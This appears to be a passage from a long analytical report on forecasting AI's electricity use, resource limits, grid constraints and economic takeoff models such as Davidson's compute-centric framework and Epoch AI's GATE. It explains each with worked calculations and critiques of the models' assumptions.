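Past forecasts of computing's electricity use were often far too high. *Feeding the Machine*, by Özgün, McConnell and colleagues, cites a 1999 Forbes article which predicted that the internet and personal computers would need nearly half of US electricity within a decade, but they used a few per cent. In 2015, researchers predicted that data centres' electricity consumption would triple in ten years, but it stayed at around 1 to 2 per cent of the world total for the rest of the 2010s.

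These forecasts extended the growth of computing without allowing enough for efficiency. Data centres' electricity use worldwide doubled between 2000 and 2005, rose by 56 per cent in the next five years and then barely grew, as companies ran several programs on each server, improved cooling and moved work from small server rooms to large, well-run sites. A company can make most of these savings only once. According to Ostrovsky, less than half of the power in an AI data centre goes to the chips. If the chips get 45 per cent, eliminating every other use would save 55 per cent of the electricity, but growth of 1.9-fold a year would cancel that saving in about 15 months.

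The IEA's record is better but short. Its 2025 projection correctly predicted that year's growth. The agency has since raised its 2030 figure only from 945 to 950 TWh, even though investment has boomed. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) attributes the small change to bottlenecks in the supply of energy equipment and technology. One correct year doesn't show whether those bottlenecks will last until 2030.

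### When efficiency raises energy use

Greater efficiency makes a service cheaper, and people may then use more of it. This rebound effect can be large enough to raise total energy use. Suppose the price of a task is proportional to e, the energy it takes, and that a 1 per cent fall in price raises the number of tasks by ε per cent. The number of tasks is then proportional to e^(−ε), so

total energy use ∝ e × e^(−ε) = e^(1−ε)

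If ε is above one, the exponent is negative, and reducing e increases the total. Halving the energy per task has these effects:

| Price elasticity (ε) | Number of tasks | Total energy use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | Down 29% |
| 1 | 2-fold | No change |
| 1.5 | 2.8-fold | Up 41% |

In practice, energy is only part of the price. An H100 chip uses about 0.7 kilowatts, or perhaps 1.4 with its share of cooling and other equipment, which is 12,000 kilowatt-hours a year. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about $600 a year. The chip itself costs about $25,000, or $5,000 a year over five years, so electricity is roughly a tenth of the combined cost. Halving the energy per task would therefore reduce the price by only 5 per cent. With an elasticity of 1.5, the number of tasks would rise by 8 per cent and total energy use would fall by 46 per cent. For small improvements,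 energy use rises only if the elasticity multiplied by energy's share of the price exceeds one, which here requires an elasticity above 10.

The type of efficiency therefore matters as much as the elasticity. A chip that uses less power saves only electricity, while an algorithm that halves the computation in a task also halves the chip time, so it lowers nearly the whole price and the original condition applies. Forecasters who use a single efficiency figure for both will misjudge the rebound.

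The IEA's figures allow a rough estimate of the elasticity. If energy per task fell tenfold in 2025 while AI-focused centres used 50 per cent more electricity, the number of comparable tasks rose 15-fold. If prices fell in step with energy and nothing else affected demand, the elasticity would be ln 15 / ln 10 = 1.2. But AI also became more capable, which would have raised demand at any price, so the true elasticity may well be below one.

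The mix of tasks can matter even more. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, less than a microwave uses in ten seconds. Some video, reasoning and agent tasks use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text. If 1 per cent of requests switched from simple text to tasks that use 1,000 times as much energy, average energy per request would rise to about 11 times its previous level, cancelling a year in which efficiency improved tenfold.

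When computing power is scarce, price does not predict the rebound well. If a company has more customers than its chips can serve, a more efficient algorithm lets it serve more of them, but the chips keep running at full power. Its electricity use then depends on how many chips it can install.

### Two models of long-run demand

Kim and colleagues put AI into the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), which connects the economy with energy, land use and emissions. They added a sector that turns electricity into computation and ran the model for the US to 2050. In their baseline, the energy used per computation never falls. AI data centres use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, roughly 10 per cent of the country's electricity.

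Kim and colleagues then changed the assumptions one at a time. Varying the price elasticity between 0.2 and 1.2 changed electricity use by no more than 5 per cent. Raising the income elasticity, which measures how demand responds to economic growth, from 2.5 to 3.5 increased mid-century use by about 150 per cent. When they assumed that chip performance doubled every 2.34 years until 2035, or rose 1.34-fold a year, electricity use fell so low that they call the result implausible and treat it as a stress test.

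That result comes from how the model treats demand. AI demand depends mainly on income, and the model has no term for AI becoming more capable. Baseline electricity use doubles between 2030 and 2050. With fixed energy per computation, computation also only doubles, growing by 3.5 per cent a year. An efficiency gain of 34 per cent a year far exceeds that growth, but actual computing capacity has been growing by 150 per cent a year.

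The small effect of prices is also weak evidence against a rebound. Kim and colleagues varied the price elasticity while keeping energy per computation fixed, so the price of computing probably changed too little to affect demand much. A better test would combine a high price elasticity with rapid gains in efficiency. The study is more useful for its account of timing. If efficiency improves quickly and then stalls, electricity use can stay low for years before growing demand pushes it up, so a decade of low use would not prove that efficiency gains had permanently offset demand.

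Özgün and colleagues at DNV, a Norwegian company that assesses industrial risks, built a model with more feedback. In it, cheaper computing attracts users, their spending pays for more data centres, and experience in making chips lowers costs further. If energy costs rise too far relative to prices, companies put more effort into efficiency. Chip production and the power grid limit how many data centres companies can build.

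In this model, AI overtakes general computing in the 2030s, and efficiency gains offset only part of the extra demand. Growth slows as chip-making approaches physical limits and, in some places, as the grid can't meet demand. Özgün and colleagues conclude that energy demand will rise but stay under control. This result depends partly on their assumption that adoption follows the number of internet users, as well as price and quality. The number of people online has a ceiling, but one person can run hundreds of AI agents. A forecaster adapting the model should let computation per user rise and check whether growth still slows.

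### Energy use in the rest of the economy

AI can also change how much energy offices, factories and lorries use. He and colleagues estimate this for the US with a formula that compares savings with extra activity:

change in energy use = E × [(1 − s)(1 + b) − 1]

For work that AI could affect, s is the fraction of energy saved per unit of output and b is the fractional increase in activity. Energy use breaks even when b = s/(1 − s), so a 20 per cent saving disappears if activity rises by 25 per cent. Entirely new services are counted separately.

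They estimate that full adoption would save 0.22 quads a year in commercial buildings but add 1.25 in industry and 1.12 in freight and other commercial transport, a net increase of about 2.16 quads (90 per cent range 0.52 to 4.12). A quad is about 293 TWh, and the figures include fuels as well as electricity. They compare the increase with the 0.6 quads that US data centres used in 2023. But full adoption is years away, and the 100 GW of AI data centres in Ostrovsky's extrapolation for 2030 would use 3 quads a year.

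The different signs for the three sectors come largely from one assumption. He and colleagues multiply the extra activity by a factor for how strongly each sector's customers respond to lower costs. The factor is 0.3 to 0.7 for commercial buildings and 1.5 to 2.5 for industry and transport. Using the midpoints of their other ranges, and leaving out new services, gives these changes in the affected energy:

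| Sector | Factor of 0.5 | Factor of 1 | Factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial buildings | −4% | +6% | +27% |
| Industry | −5% | +7% | +31% |
| Transport | −5% | +9% | +38% |

When all three sectors are given the same factor, they move in the same direction. He and colleagues report that the direction of change in each sector holds in 88 to 99 per cent of their simulations, but the simulations draw the factors from these separate ranges. The ranges have some basis, because cheaper freight leads to more freight, while cheaper heating does not make a company want many more offices. But no one has yet measured the rebound from AI in these sectors.

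The units are also a problem. Studies usually state a rebound as the share of a saving that extra use cancels out. A 32 per cent rebound in road transport, one of the estimates behind the model, would then leave 68 per cent of the saving. When He and colleagues use a more cautious conversion, the total increase falls by half, to 1.1 quads.

The IEA is more optimistic. It estimates that known uses of AI could save 13 exajoules by 2035, or 3 per cent of the world's final energy consumption, if companies overcome the barriers to adopting them. But faster economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent. Because the two effects are similar in size, it is unclear whether together they would raise or lower energy use. In *Understanding AI Energy Use*, Koomey and Masanet consider all such indirect effects deeply uncertain and the electricity used to run AI the easiest part to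 analyse. A forecast should therefore report data centres' electricity use separately, so that guesses about indirect effects do not obscure a better estimate.

### World3 and finite resources

World3 is the oldest well-known model of how physical limits affect growth. The 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* used it to simulate population, industry, food, resources and pollution until 2100. In the standard run, industry grows exponentially until resources run short and output collapses. If resources are doubled, pollution causes a collapse instead. Very rapid technological progress leads to a decline but not a collapse.

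In *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model*, Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker (2025) added data centres to the 2004 version of World3. They assumed that more data centres cause more pollution, and the rest of the model responded as they expected. This shows that World3 can include computing, but it isn't evidence of how much harm AI will do, because the extra pollution was an assumption. They also left out ways in which AI might reduce pollution or find substitutes for scarce materials.

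Economists have criticised World3 since the 1970s because it gives too little weight to prices and innovation, and because small changes in a few numbers can switch its results from growth to collapse. Guliyeva and colleagues reply that later data have followed several of its scenarios fairly closely. The scenarios differ most in the decades still to come, so a good fit so far is little evidence of which one is right.

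If a resource would last N years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a continuous rate r, it lasts ln(1 + rN)/r years. A 100-year supply lasts 46 years at 3 per cent growth and 18 years at 15 per cent. Doubling the supply adds 19 years in the first case but only 4 in the second. The formula is a poor forecast for any actual metal, because rising prices encourage recycling, substitution and new mines, but it shows why larger reserves add so little time when use grows exponentially at a high rate.

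### Robots that build robots

AI could make resource use grow much faster if robots ran industry. Forethought's chip production loop could extend to mines, power plants and the rest of industry, so that output compounds without more human workers.

Its speed depends mainly on payback time, the years that robots and their factories need to produce goods worth their own cost. If industry reinvests 80 per cent of its output and 10 per cent of its equipment wears out each year, the growth rate is 0.8 divided by the payback time, minus 0.1:

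| Payback time | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 30% a year | 2.3 years |
| 4 years | 10% a year | 6.9 years |
| 8 years | 0% | Never |

The payback time has to cover the whole supply chain. If a robot earns back its price in two years but the copper mine and power plant that supply it take ten, industry will take longer than 2.3 years to double. With a constant payback time, growth is also only exponential. For growth to accelerate, robots would have to keep shortening the payback time through better designs.

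The supply of energy would eventually stop this growth. If output grew by 30 per cent a year and energy per unit of output fell by 2 per cent a year, energy use would grow by about 27 per cent a year. The world now uses about 20 terawatts, and roughly 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. At that growth rate, industry would need all of that sunlight after about 37 years.

There is little sign of this loop so far. He et al. find almost no use of AI in physical and manual jobs, where robots lack dexterity and companies replace equipment slowly. Use is higher among people who direct machines from a screen, at 12 per cent of tasks for machine-tool programmers and 7 per cent for gas plant operators. A forecast of rapid industrial growth should rest on evidence that robots are taking over work in mines and factories, not on progress in office software.

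### Getting power to the chips

In the next few years, waits for equipment and grid connections are likely to limit data centres more than the total energy supply. The IEA plots delays for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines on a scale of two to six years. Crosier and colleagues cite waits of five to seven years for new turbines, and turbine orders rose 70 per cent in 2025. If AI's power demand kept growing 1.9-fold a year, it would rise 26-fold in five years. An electricity company would have to decide now whether to build for that growth, and would lose a lot of money if it built and the demand never came.

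PJM, which runs the grid in 13 US states and the District of Columbia, raised its demand forecast for 2028–29 by about 2 GW, largely because of data centres. But its July 2026 auction for that year attracted only about 0.5 GW of new supply.

Crosier and colleagues model why high prices may not bring in enough new power plants. Each new plant lowers the price an investor receives for electricity from its existing plants. In their simulation of Texas, the investor builds the most profitable amount, and wholesale prices rise from $30 to between $46 and $49 per megawatt-hour over six years. But the model assumes that a single investor receives the revenue from every plant on the grid. Competing companies would ignore the losses they caused each other and build more, so prices would rise less. The model also assumes that ordinary customers give up electricity altogether at $70 per megawatt-hour.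 If they are less sensitive to price, shortages would push prices higher than in the simulation.

High electricity prices would do little to discourage AI companies. Raising the wholesale price from $30 to $60 per megawatt-hour would add about $370 a year to the cost of running an H100, or 7 per cent of the combined yearly cost of the chip and its electricity. A year's delay in powering the chip costs far more, because the company loses a fifth of the chip's five-year life.

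Companies are therefore trying to avoid the queues. Elon Musk's xAI opened a 140-megawatt data centre in 122 days by installing its own gas turbines, according to Ostrovsky. But the IEA finds that reliable on-site gas power requires 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the data centre uses, and that only about a fifth of such US projects have begun clearing land or building. It expects these projects to supply 15 to 27 GW by 2030.

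Using the existing grid better could free up more capacity. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the US grid has room for 76 GW of data centres if they cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25 per cent at times of peak demand, equivalent to switching off for 22 hours a year. Data centres would lose much less computing this way than by waiting years for a connection, though operators would still have to solve technical problems and avoid interrupting customers.

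### Local opposition

The IEA reports that more communities are resisting data centres because of electricity prices and environmental damage. In Memphis, nitrogen dioxide rose sharply in neighbourhoods near an xAI data centre after the company installed gas turbines. After household bills rose 20 per cent in parts of New Jersey, both candidates for governor campaigned on electricity costs in 2025. Ireland put a moratorium on grid connections for new data centres.

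Whether data centres raise household bills depends on the local grid. Where the grid has spare capacity, a new customer helps pay its fixed costs. Ostrovsky notes that states with many data centres, such as Virginia and Iowa, often had smaller price rises than the US average between 2020 and 2025. But in early 2026, wholesale prices in PJM's region were 76 per cent higher than a year earlier, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres.

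Opposition lowers the growth rate only if it blocks a rising share of projects. If communities cancel 20 per cent of planned capacity every year, the total is 20 per cent lower but grows at the same rate. With growth of 1.9-fold a year, that delays the industry by about four months. If the cancelled share rises from 20 to 60 per cent in a year, new capacity is half what it would have been. Cancellations are therefore most useful to forecasters when measured as a share of planned gigawatts. Forecasters should also exclude projects that move elsewhere and those that would have failed anyway, since many proposals never go ahead.

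### Water and metals

Water is mostly a local limit. Evaporating one litre removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a data centre that cooled itself entirely by evaporation would need about 1.5 litres for each kilowatt-hour of electricity. If every data centre had done this in 2025, they would have evaporated about 0.7 cubic kilometres of water, or 0.02 per cent of the roughly 4,000 cubic kilometres that people take from rivers, lakes and aquifers each year. Power stations and chip factories use additional water.

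A single 1 GW site, however, would need 36 million litres of water a day, as much as about 30,000 American homes. In a dry region, that could stop a project. Closed cooling systems need much less water but usually use more electricity, so a shortage of one can worsen a shortage of the other.

For metals, how fast demand grows matters more than current use. If a data centre and its power supply need 30 tonnes of copper per megawatt, adding 30 GW in a year would take 900,000 tonnes, about 4 per cent of the 23 million tonnes that mines produce each year. If additions doubled every year, they would take 16 per cent of that output after two years and 31 per cent after three. New mines often take more than a decade to open, so the industry would have to outbid other users or switch to aluminium.

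Supply problems could arise sooner in smaller markets. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artficial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) includes raw materials among the direct environmental costs of AI hardware. The IEA notes that a few producers, notably in China, supply critical inputs for some power equipment, and that trade restrictions have already affected minerals and batteries for data centres. An export ban can halt production even when the metal is plentiful in the ground.

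### Whether AI speeds up or delays solar power and batteries

AI companies could make clean power cheaper by buying more of it. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total ever produced. Suppose the world has installed 3,000 GW and demand from data centres adds another 300 GW. That is only 0.14 of a doubling, so prices fall by an extra 3 per cent. For a young technology with just 1 GW installed and the same learning rate, an order for 3 GW would double the total twice and cut the price by 36 per cent.

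AI demand should therefore help new kinds of storage and nuclear power more than ordinary solar panels. Share prices analysed by the IEA fit this pattern, with no general gain for energy companies from AI but a closer link for makers of turbines and electrical equipment, some nuclear companies and some energy start-ups. One data centre operator has ordered a battery with four times the energy capacity of the previous record-holder.

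Data centres also need batteries to smooth out their own power use, which can swing by more than half of a centre's capacity within a second. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030. With the right incentives, these batteries could also support the grid and make it easier to add solar power.

For now, the rush for electricity favours gas. Ostrovsky estimates that the non-renewable share of data centres' electricity rose from about 60 per cent in 2020 to 65 per cent in 2026. A gas plant built for a data centre can run for decades. Data centres also compete with solar farms for grid connections and transformers. If AI investment raises interest rates, the cost of solar power will rise more than that of gas, because nearly all of solar's cost is upfront.

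Neither effect is likely to change the world trend much by 2030. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that world electricity demand grew 3 per cent that year, or about 800 TWh, with data centres accounting for roughly 70 TWh of the increase. IIR's *IEA 2026 electricity report* gives a forecast of 3.6 per cent annual growth to 2030, with nearly 80 per cent of the increase coming from emerging economies. Whether those economies choose solar or coal will matter more than what powers American data centres.

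Other events can also hide AI's influence. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that the energy crisis around the Strait of Hormuz is speeding up the switch to electricity. A rise in solar panel or battery sales in 2026 could come from that crisis even if AI had no effect. A forecaster could compare regions with many data centres to similar regions with few, and check whether solar farms in the first group get grid connections earlier or later than those in the second.

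## Combining the loops in a model of the whole economy

Separate forecasts of software, chips and revenue can contradict each other. A forecaster might assume that spending on chips keeps doubling while the economy that pays for them grows by 3 per cent a year. A model of the whole economy avoids this by tracking money as well as technology. In such a model, AI does some of the work, which adds to output, and part of that output buys more AI.

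Three models of this kind appeared between 2023 and 2026. They share many parts but differ in how they set investment and the speed at which AI takes over tasks, and those two choices largely determine their results.

### Davidson's compute-centric framework

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. He weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020. A task counted as readily automatable only if companies could profitably hand it to AI within a year and had enough chips to replace everyone doing it.

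The central quantity is the effective computation in the largest training run:

effective computation = algorithmic efficiency × performance per dollar × spending on the run

Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much effective computation as AI able to do 20 per cent of them, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. The evidence for this gap was thin. GPT-3 had used about 300 times as much training computation as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that the gap might be two steps of that size, or 90,000 times. An extrapolation from human brain size and IQ suggested a gap of only about 100 times.

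He first estimated how fast people would cross the gap without help from AI. Effective computation would grow about 3.2-fold a year and reach a 10,000-fold increase in eight years. A fuller simulation, with more delays, gave 12 years. When AI also did part of the research and raised economic output, the time fell to about five years.

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out the equations behind that simulation. Goods and services, hardware research and software research each have a production function, which combines capital, labour and effective computation. The simulation repeats four steps:

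1. Multiply the three factors above to get the effective computation in the largest training run.
2. Use an assumed curve to convert this into the share of tasks that AI can do.
3. Calculate economic output and research progress with AI doing those tasks.
4. Update algorithmic efficiency, performance per dollar and spending, and start again.

In step 3, if AI automates a share x of tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x). With unlimited AI workers, Davidson's central assumption about bottlenecks gives a maximum of 1/(1 − x)³. Automating half of all tasks therefore multiplies output by between two and eight.

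Progress speeds up most near the end, because training an AI system takes far more computation than running it. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes an example in which training takes 10³² computations over four months and one AI researcher needs 10¹⁶ computations a second. A tenth of the training chips could then run 100 million AI researchers. If doubling algorithmic efficiency takes 4 million researcher-years by then, these AI researchers could do it in about two weeks, assuming they could all work at once without duplicating effort, though the example allows a month.

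Davidson then ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from ranges he considered plausible. The median time from 20 to 100 per cent was 2.9 years, with a 10 per cent chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10 per cent chance of more than 12.5. The median date for full automation was 2043. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 3.6 years and 2045 for another version of the model.

### What has happened to its inputs

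Several of Davidson's inputs soon proved too conservative. He assumed that investors would "wake up" to AI and start spending much more. His guess for when this would happen was 2034, according to Astral Codex Ten, which in mid-2023 already called that date far too late. Davidson also assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two and a half years, but later estimates range from threefold to tenfold growth a year. He expected world spending on AI chips to double about every three years after the wake-up, but it has recently doubled in one year.

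Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, performance per dollar 1.25-fold and spending twofold, and the largest training run keeps the same share of spending. Effective computation then grows 7.5-fold a year:

| Size of the gap | Years to cross it |
|---|---|
| 100-fold | 2.3 |
| 10,000-fold | 4.6 |
| 100-million-fold | 9.1 |

If spending stopped growing after three years, crossing the 10,000-fold gap would take 5.4 years instead of 4.6. Davidson found that AI's help made the crossing about 2.5 times as fast. But dividing 4.6 years by 2.5 would count some of that help twice, because today's growth rates already include it.

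The size of the gap matters more than the recent changes in growth rates. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a detailed critique, mainly challenges the estimate of that size. The reviewer pointed out that AI had passed the best people in some fields while barely starting in others, so the computation needed to go from beginner to champion at Go is weak evidence of the distance between the easiest and hardest jobs. The reviewer also objected to averaging estimates that are really lower bounds. If one argument shows that the gap is at least 100-fold and another shows that it is at least 10,000-fold, then the gap is at least 10,000-fold.

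This would make the transition slower than Davidson's model suggests. But the reviewer also thought that a new technique might bring full automation much sooner. The example given was "chain of thought", in which a model works through a problem in writing. Developers have since built reasoning models on that idea, and these have improved faster than other models on most measures. An economic model in which automation rises smoothly with computation leaves out such jumps.

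The reviewer suggested starting the model in 2012 and checking how well it predicted the following ten years. That would usefully test the growth equations, but it could not test the size of the gap, because AI was nowhere near automating 20 per cent of cognitive tasks then.

### How money moves through GATE

In Davidson's framework, the forecaster sets how quickly people raise their spending on AI. Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) instead determines investment itself, by calculating how much spending would be worthwhile.

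Money goes through the model in a loop:

- **Investment to computation.** The economy spends money on chips, factories and data centres, and on research into hardware and software. Better hardware improves only new chips, but better software improves every chip already installed. Expanding very quickly costs extra.
- **Computation to automation.** Some of the computation trains AI and the rest runs it. More training increases the share of tasks that AI can do, and more running supplies extra "digital workers" for those tasks. This resembles Tadepalli's division between capability and efficiency.
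- **Automation to output.** Digital workers and people do the tasks, using ordinary capital and a resource in fixed supply, such as land.
- **Output to investment.** The economy consumes part of its output and invests the rest in AI and other capital.

In simplified form, the last two steps are

Y = F(N, K, Z)

N = (n₁^ρ + n₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ)

Y = consumption + investment in AI + other investment

Y is output, N is total labour, K is capital and Z is the fixed resource. Each n is the amount of human or AI work done on one task. GATE sets ρ at −0.65, so extra work on one task is a poor substitute for missing work on another.

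GATE then searches for the investment path that maximizes a typical household's lifetime welfare, giving future consumption somewhat less weight than consumption today. An imaginary "social planner" makes every decision and, in the standard version, knows exactly how each dollar spent will affect AI.

The planner in *GATE* invests heavily, and in the model's first published results automation raised world growth to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3 per cent a year. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth could exceed 20 per cent a year once AI had automated 30 per cent of tasks. Growth above 30 per cent, which they define as "explosive", required automating 50 to 70 per cent of tasks.

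With its standard settings, the model predicted growth of 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho called extremely unlikely. Bond investors evidently agree. Expecting such growth would imply real interest rates of about 24 per cent under the interest-rate rule described earlier, with impatience of 1 per cent and curvature of 1, but the 10-year real yield was 2.91 per cent in early December 2026.

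### Why the planner invests so much

GATE's best policy for 2025 was to invest $25 trillion in AI, or 24 per cent of world output. The largest cloud companies will invest about $800 billion in 2026, which is 0.7 per cent of world output.

Potlogea and Ho explain the planner's choice by the value of human work, for which employers pay about $50 trillion a year worldwide. Suppose AI will be able to supply that much extra work in ten years, and that spending $25 trillion now would bring the date forward by one year. The additional year would be worth $50 trillion when it came. Discounted at 5 per cent a year, that is $31 trillion today, so the planner should spend the money. If there were only an even chance that full automation was possible, the expected benefit would fall to about $15 trillion, which is less than the $25 trillion spent.

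Epoch AI built three optional frictions into the model to make it more realistic:

- AI developers ignore much of the benefit that their research brings to others, so they invest less in it.
- Investors think there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will never automate more than 30 per cent of tasks.
- People who lose their work to AI never move to other tasks.

The first friction barely changed initial investment. Adding the second reduced it from 24 to about 15 per cent of output, still more than 20 times the cloud companies' share in 2026. With all three frictions, the world economy grew by 12 per cent a year when AI had automated 40 per cent of tasks, and growth still became explosive around full automation.

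Growth continues despite the frictions because they do not change GATE's central assumption about labour, which is that the number of digital workers can grow as fast as chips and algorithms allow, while the number of people grows slowly. The size of the human workforce therefore no longer limits the tasks that AI takes over.

Potlogea and Ho suggested further reasons why real investment is so much lower, including future regulation and taxes, the cost of robots, and investors' reluctance to believe in drastic change. They could not identify the main reason, but took the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The gap is probably better evidence that GATE leaves out important costs. Nobody could have bought $25 trillion of AI equipment in 2025, because orders for turbines and transformers worth a small fraction of that already took years to fill.

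### What GATE's reviewers thought

The economist Ben Golub praised the model in a review published by Epoch AI, particularly for separating hardware, which improves only new equipment, from software, which improves everything. His only real disagreement was with describing digital workers as labour that accumulates. He thought that algorithms, software and specialised equipment accumulate instead, and that companies can use these to switch digital workers on and off as needed. He also considered the model's fixed ρ a significant limitation. AI that now helps experienced staff with routine work might later manage or replace them, so it could first raise the value of their work and then reduce it. Golub thought that letting ρ change, or differ across the economy, could alter many of the model's conclusions.

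He also wanted the model to include taxes and subsidies. Companies do not receive all the benefits of their research, which leads them to invest too little, but they also do not bear all the risks that AI creates, which leads them to invest too much. GATE includes only the first effect.

Ryan Greenblatt thought the model's forecasts were far too conservative. In comments also published by Epoch AI, he objected to "fatal assumptions" that amount to ignoring AI that works faster or better than people. Even the model's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his median forecast. He also noted that GATE does not set aside computation for research experiments, which he thought used more computation than training.

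Errors in opposite directions do not have to cancel out, so criticism from both sides is less reassuring than Potlogea and Ho take it to be. The two sets of objections also matter at different times. Slow adoption and a shortage of robots would mostly delay the early growth, while superhuman AI would mostly change what happens later.

Given the limitations that Epoch AI lists, GATE is least reliable after full automation. Its set of tasks is fixed, so once AI can do them all, more computation only adds more workers of the same kind, and no new occupations appear for people to move into. GATE also assumes that AI can do manual work without robots, which makes growth too fast, and that technologies outside AI never improve, which makes it too slow. Nor can it easily represent a software explosion that outpaces economic growth. Potlogea and Ho found that algorithmic efficiency could rise by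 several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as 1,000 per cent.

For these reasons, Epoch AI presents the results as patterns to expect under certain assumptions rather than as its own forecasts. It also warns that the program sometimes fails to find the best investment path. Users can check a surprising result by changing an input slightly. If the result changes a lot, the search has probably failed.

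### A network of four sectors

Davidson and colleagues published a simpler model through the National Bureau of Economic Research in 2026. The forecaster chooses an automation share for each sector, rather than having the model predict it, and the model calculates whether growth becomes superexponential. Davidson and colleagues call such growth "explosive", but Potlogea and Ho use the word differently. An economy that grew by a steady 35 per cent a year would be explosive in GATE but not in Davidson and colleagues' model, because its growth rate would not be rising.

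The network links research in different sectors. Better software helps chip researchers, and better chips help software researchers. Higher output also pays for more of both. With the values that Davidson and colleagues use, growth is superexponential if

s + 5h + 0.53g + p > 1

The letters are the automation shares in software research (s), hardware research (h), general research (g) and the production of goods and services (p).

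A simplified version shows where the condition comes from. The number of AI workers is algorithmic efficiency times performance per dollar times spending on chips, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. Suppose AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in the other three sectors, and the number of AI workers grows by 10 per cent. In steady growth, with human effort fixed, this leads to:

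- 10 per cent more algorithmic efficiency, because software research has a return of 1 and AI does all of it
- 2.5 per cent more performance per dollar, because hardware research has a return of 5 and AI does a twentieth of it
- 0.3 per cent more output from general research
- 0.5 per cent more output from AI's direct contribution to production

If spending on chips rises in line with output, the number of AI workers grows by another 13.3 per cent. Each round of growth is a third larger than the one before, so the sum in the condition is 1.33. In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, this case leads within six years to a singularity, where the equations give an infinite value.

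### Changing the assumptions

The next table keeps the automation shares from that case, except where it shows a change:

| Change | Sum | Superexponential? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | Yes |
| Return to hardware research is 1 instead of 5 | 1.13 | Yes |
| No automation outside software research | 1.00 | No, exactly at the threshold |
| Return to software research is 0.5 instead of 1 | 0.83 | No |
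| Both returns are lower | 0.63 | No |

Because the software return is set at 1, full automation of software research brings the sum exactly to the threshold, and even slight automation elsewhere pushes it above. With 5 per cent automation elsewhere, the explosion disappears if the software return is below 0.67. The estimates in the earlier section on AI research ranged from 0.7 to 2.1, so all of them give an explosion, though the lowest barely does.

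The need for computing power to run experiments could also remove most of the margin. Greenblatt suggests that labour supplies 55 per cent of software research effort and computing power for experiments the other 45 per cent. With that split, the sum would fall from 1.33 to 0.88 if that computing power stayed fixed. In a growing economy, however, better chips and higher spending would allow more experiments, bringing the sum back to about 1.02. A software loop that would fade by itself can therefore keep accelerating with help from the rest of the economy, though only just in this example.

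The hardware return matters more when automation is spread evenly. If AI does the same share of the work in every sector, growth is superexponential when 7.53 times that share exceeds 1, which happens at 13 per cent. This assumes the historical hardware return of 5. The threshold rises to 22 per cent with a return of 2, which is closer to recent experience with chips, and to 28 per cent with a return of 1.

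With a return of 5, automating a fifth of hardware research would be enough to pass the threshold, even if AI did nothing else. Chip engineers have used software to lay out and test circuits for decades, so a forecaster who counted every task done by computer might conclude that the world passed the threshold long ago. Measuring automation by AI's share of research costs avoids this problem, because cheap computer work then counts for little.

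The 5 per cent share in production needs the same care because it is well above today's level. Davidson's 2023 report used AI companies' revenue as a rough guide to how much work AI does. Tunguz's figure of about $150 billion in yearly revenue is 0.3 per cent of the $50 trillion that employers pay workers. If AI costs a tenth as much as the labour it replaces, it does 3 per cent of the work. Using 0.3 per cent for all three sectors outside software research gives a sum of 1.02, and using 3 per cent gives 1.20. Both sums exceed one, but the acceleration would be weaker than in the simulation.

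### Why six years is not a forecast

At the start of the simulation, automation shares and investment rates jump to higher levels and then stay there. Davidson and colleagues themselves call this unrealistic, because companies would adopt AI and build data centres gradually.

A gradual rise in automation would delay the start of the acceleration. According to Anthropic, AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision. If that were the automation share for software research, and the other shares were 5 per cent, the sum would be 0.59 and would pass one when the software share reached 67 per cent. That would take eight months if the share kept rising by five percentage points a month, as it did between March and August, but four years if it rose by ten points a year.

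But the jump does not necessarily make the forecast too early. In the simulation, automation outside software research stays at 5 per cent for six years while AI becomes enormously more powerful. In reality it would probably rise, which would strengthen the loop. A more useful forecast would project each share separately over time and show when the sum passes one.

Like the condition for software alone, the sum doesn't determine timing, so a model can be right about whether growth accelerates but wrong by years about when. To estimate the timing, a forecaster also needs the starting growth rates.

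Ord doubts that the singularity would happen. Growth can accelerate forever without reaching infinity in finite time, as it would if the yearly gain were A × log A instead of A raised to a power above one. Ord argues that a real singularity would require the time for one trip round the feedback loop to approach zero, which is hard to imagine when the loop includes training runs and chip factories. The six-year result is best read as a date by which some factor missing from the equations would have to start limiting growth.

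The model also measures AI mainly by how much work it can do, so Tadepalli's objection to treating many weak researchers as equal to one strong one applies to it. Choosing what share of tasks is automated does at least limit which tasks the weak researchers can take over.

### The same loop inside one company

Output in these models can also mean the revenue of a single AI company. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this smaller economic loop is plainly already operating, since better models bring in money that pays for more chips. They add it to their model of AI research and find that acceleration depends on the sum of three parts:

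- the software loop, in which more capable AI finds better algorithms
- the training loop, in which revenue buys chips and data for training
- the research loop, in which revenue buys chips for experiments and AI researchers

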